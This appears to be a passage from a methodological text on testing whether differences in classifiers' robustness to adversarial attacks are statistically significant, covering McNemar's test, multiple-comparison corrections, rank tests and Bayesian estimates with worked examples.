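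Both kinds of test need a record for each input. *TA3* (2024) proposes a three-letter code for the true class, the label before the attack and the label after it. P means malicious and N means benign, so PPN is a malicious packet that the detector caught before the attack but missed after it, and PNN is one that it missed both times. A final score counts both as misses, although the attack changed the label only for PPN. The record should also identify the iteration or attack, so that readers can match results across classifiers.

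### Testing whether a difference is real

With matched records, a tester can use McNemar's test, which considers only the inputs on which exactly one of two classifiers fails. Let b be the number on which only the first fails and c the number on which only the second fails. If neither classifier is better, b and c should be about equal. The test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

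and values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. When b + c is below 25, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an exact version based on coin-flip probabilities.

Testing whether the reversal in Mosbach and colleagues' results is statistically significant requires a list of the images each model failed on, which the published percentages don't provide. After 10,000 starts, full adversarial training with pairing had failed on 143 images and half adversarial training on 118. If both faced the same 1,000 images, the number that exactly one model failed on could be anything from 25 to 261. The difference is significant if that number is below 150. If the two models' failures were unrelated, it would be about 227, and the difference would not be significant.

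McNemar's test needs one outcome per input, so it suits a single iteration or the per-input worst case. Treating all 329,900 outcomes from twenty iterations as separate packets in the test would be a mistake. For the iteration average, the tester can calculate the difference between the two classifiers' evasion rates on each packet and base the standard error on how much those differences vary across packets. Near-identical packets from one flood should count as a group.

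Testing many pairs of classifiers increases the chance of finding a difference where none exists. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares ten models on the same prompts, which makes 45 pairs, and lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0011. For four classifiers, which make six pairs, the same correction gives a threshold of 0.0083. If the classifiers faced different inputs, their results can't be paired, and the tester needs a test for independent samples. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) chooses between paired and independent tests on this basis.

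Comparisons across many datasets need another approach. In 2006, Janez Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for two classifiers and the Friedman test for more, and his recommendations are widely used. Both tests use ranks, so a large difference on one dataset can't dominate the result. But they need enough datasets. If one classifier beat another on all four of Rajhans and Khawarey's datasets, the two-sided Wilcoxon p-value would still be 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

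Applying the Friedman test to the nine smart-home feature sets would be a misuse, because they share the same packets and so are not independent datasets. Four of them are also harmless to every classifier and contribute only ties. The Bayesian network and the random forest have the same average rank, 2.2, followed by the SVM at 2.6 and J48 at 3.0. The test finds no significant difference between the classifiers (p ≈ 0.19), even though J48 is 36.6 points behind the Bayesian network under the main attack.

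Treating related results as independent can also make evidence look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026) uses a rank test to compare nine results from classical detectors of fraudulent text messages with six from transformer-based detectors. Each result is one combination of model and attack, and there were three attacks, so the results come from only three classical models and two transformers. If each model counted once, the one-sided p-value would be 0.1 even if every transformer proved more robust than every classical model. The classical models in the test may well be more fragile, but five models are too few to establish a general difference between the two types.

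Bayesian methods replace the significance threshold with a direct estimate of how likely one classifier is to be better. Suppose b was 87 and c was 62 in Mosbach and colleagues' comparison. McNemar's test would give a p-value of 0.049, just under the usual threshold. A Bayesian calculation that initially treats all splits between b and c as equally likely would give about a 98% chance that half adversarial training is more robust on images of this kind, and roughly a 90% chance that its lead is more than one point. The second figure is more useful to someone choosing a defence, because a real difference can still be too small to matter.

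McNemar's test and this Bayesian calculation compare two trained classifiers. A claim about two types of classifier would also need several training samples and the corrected variance.
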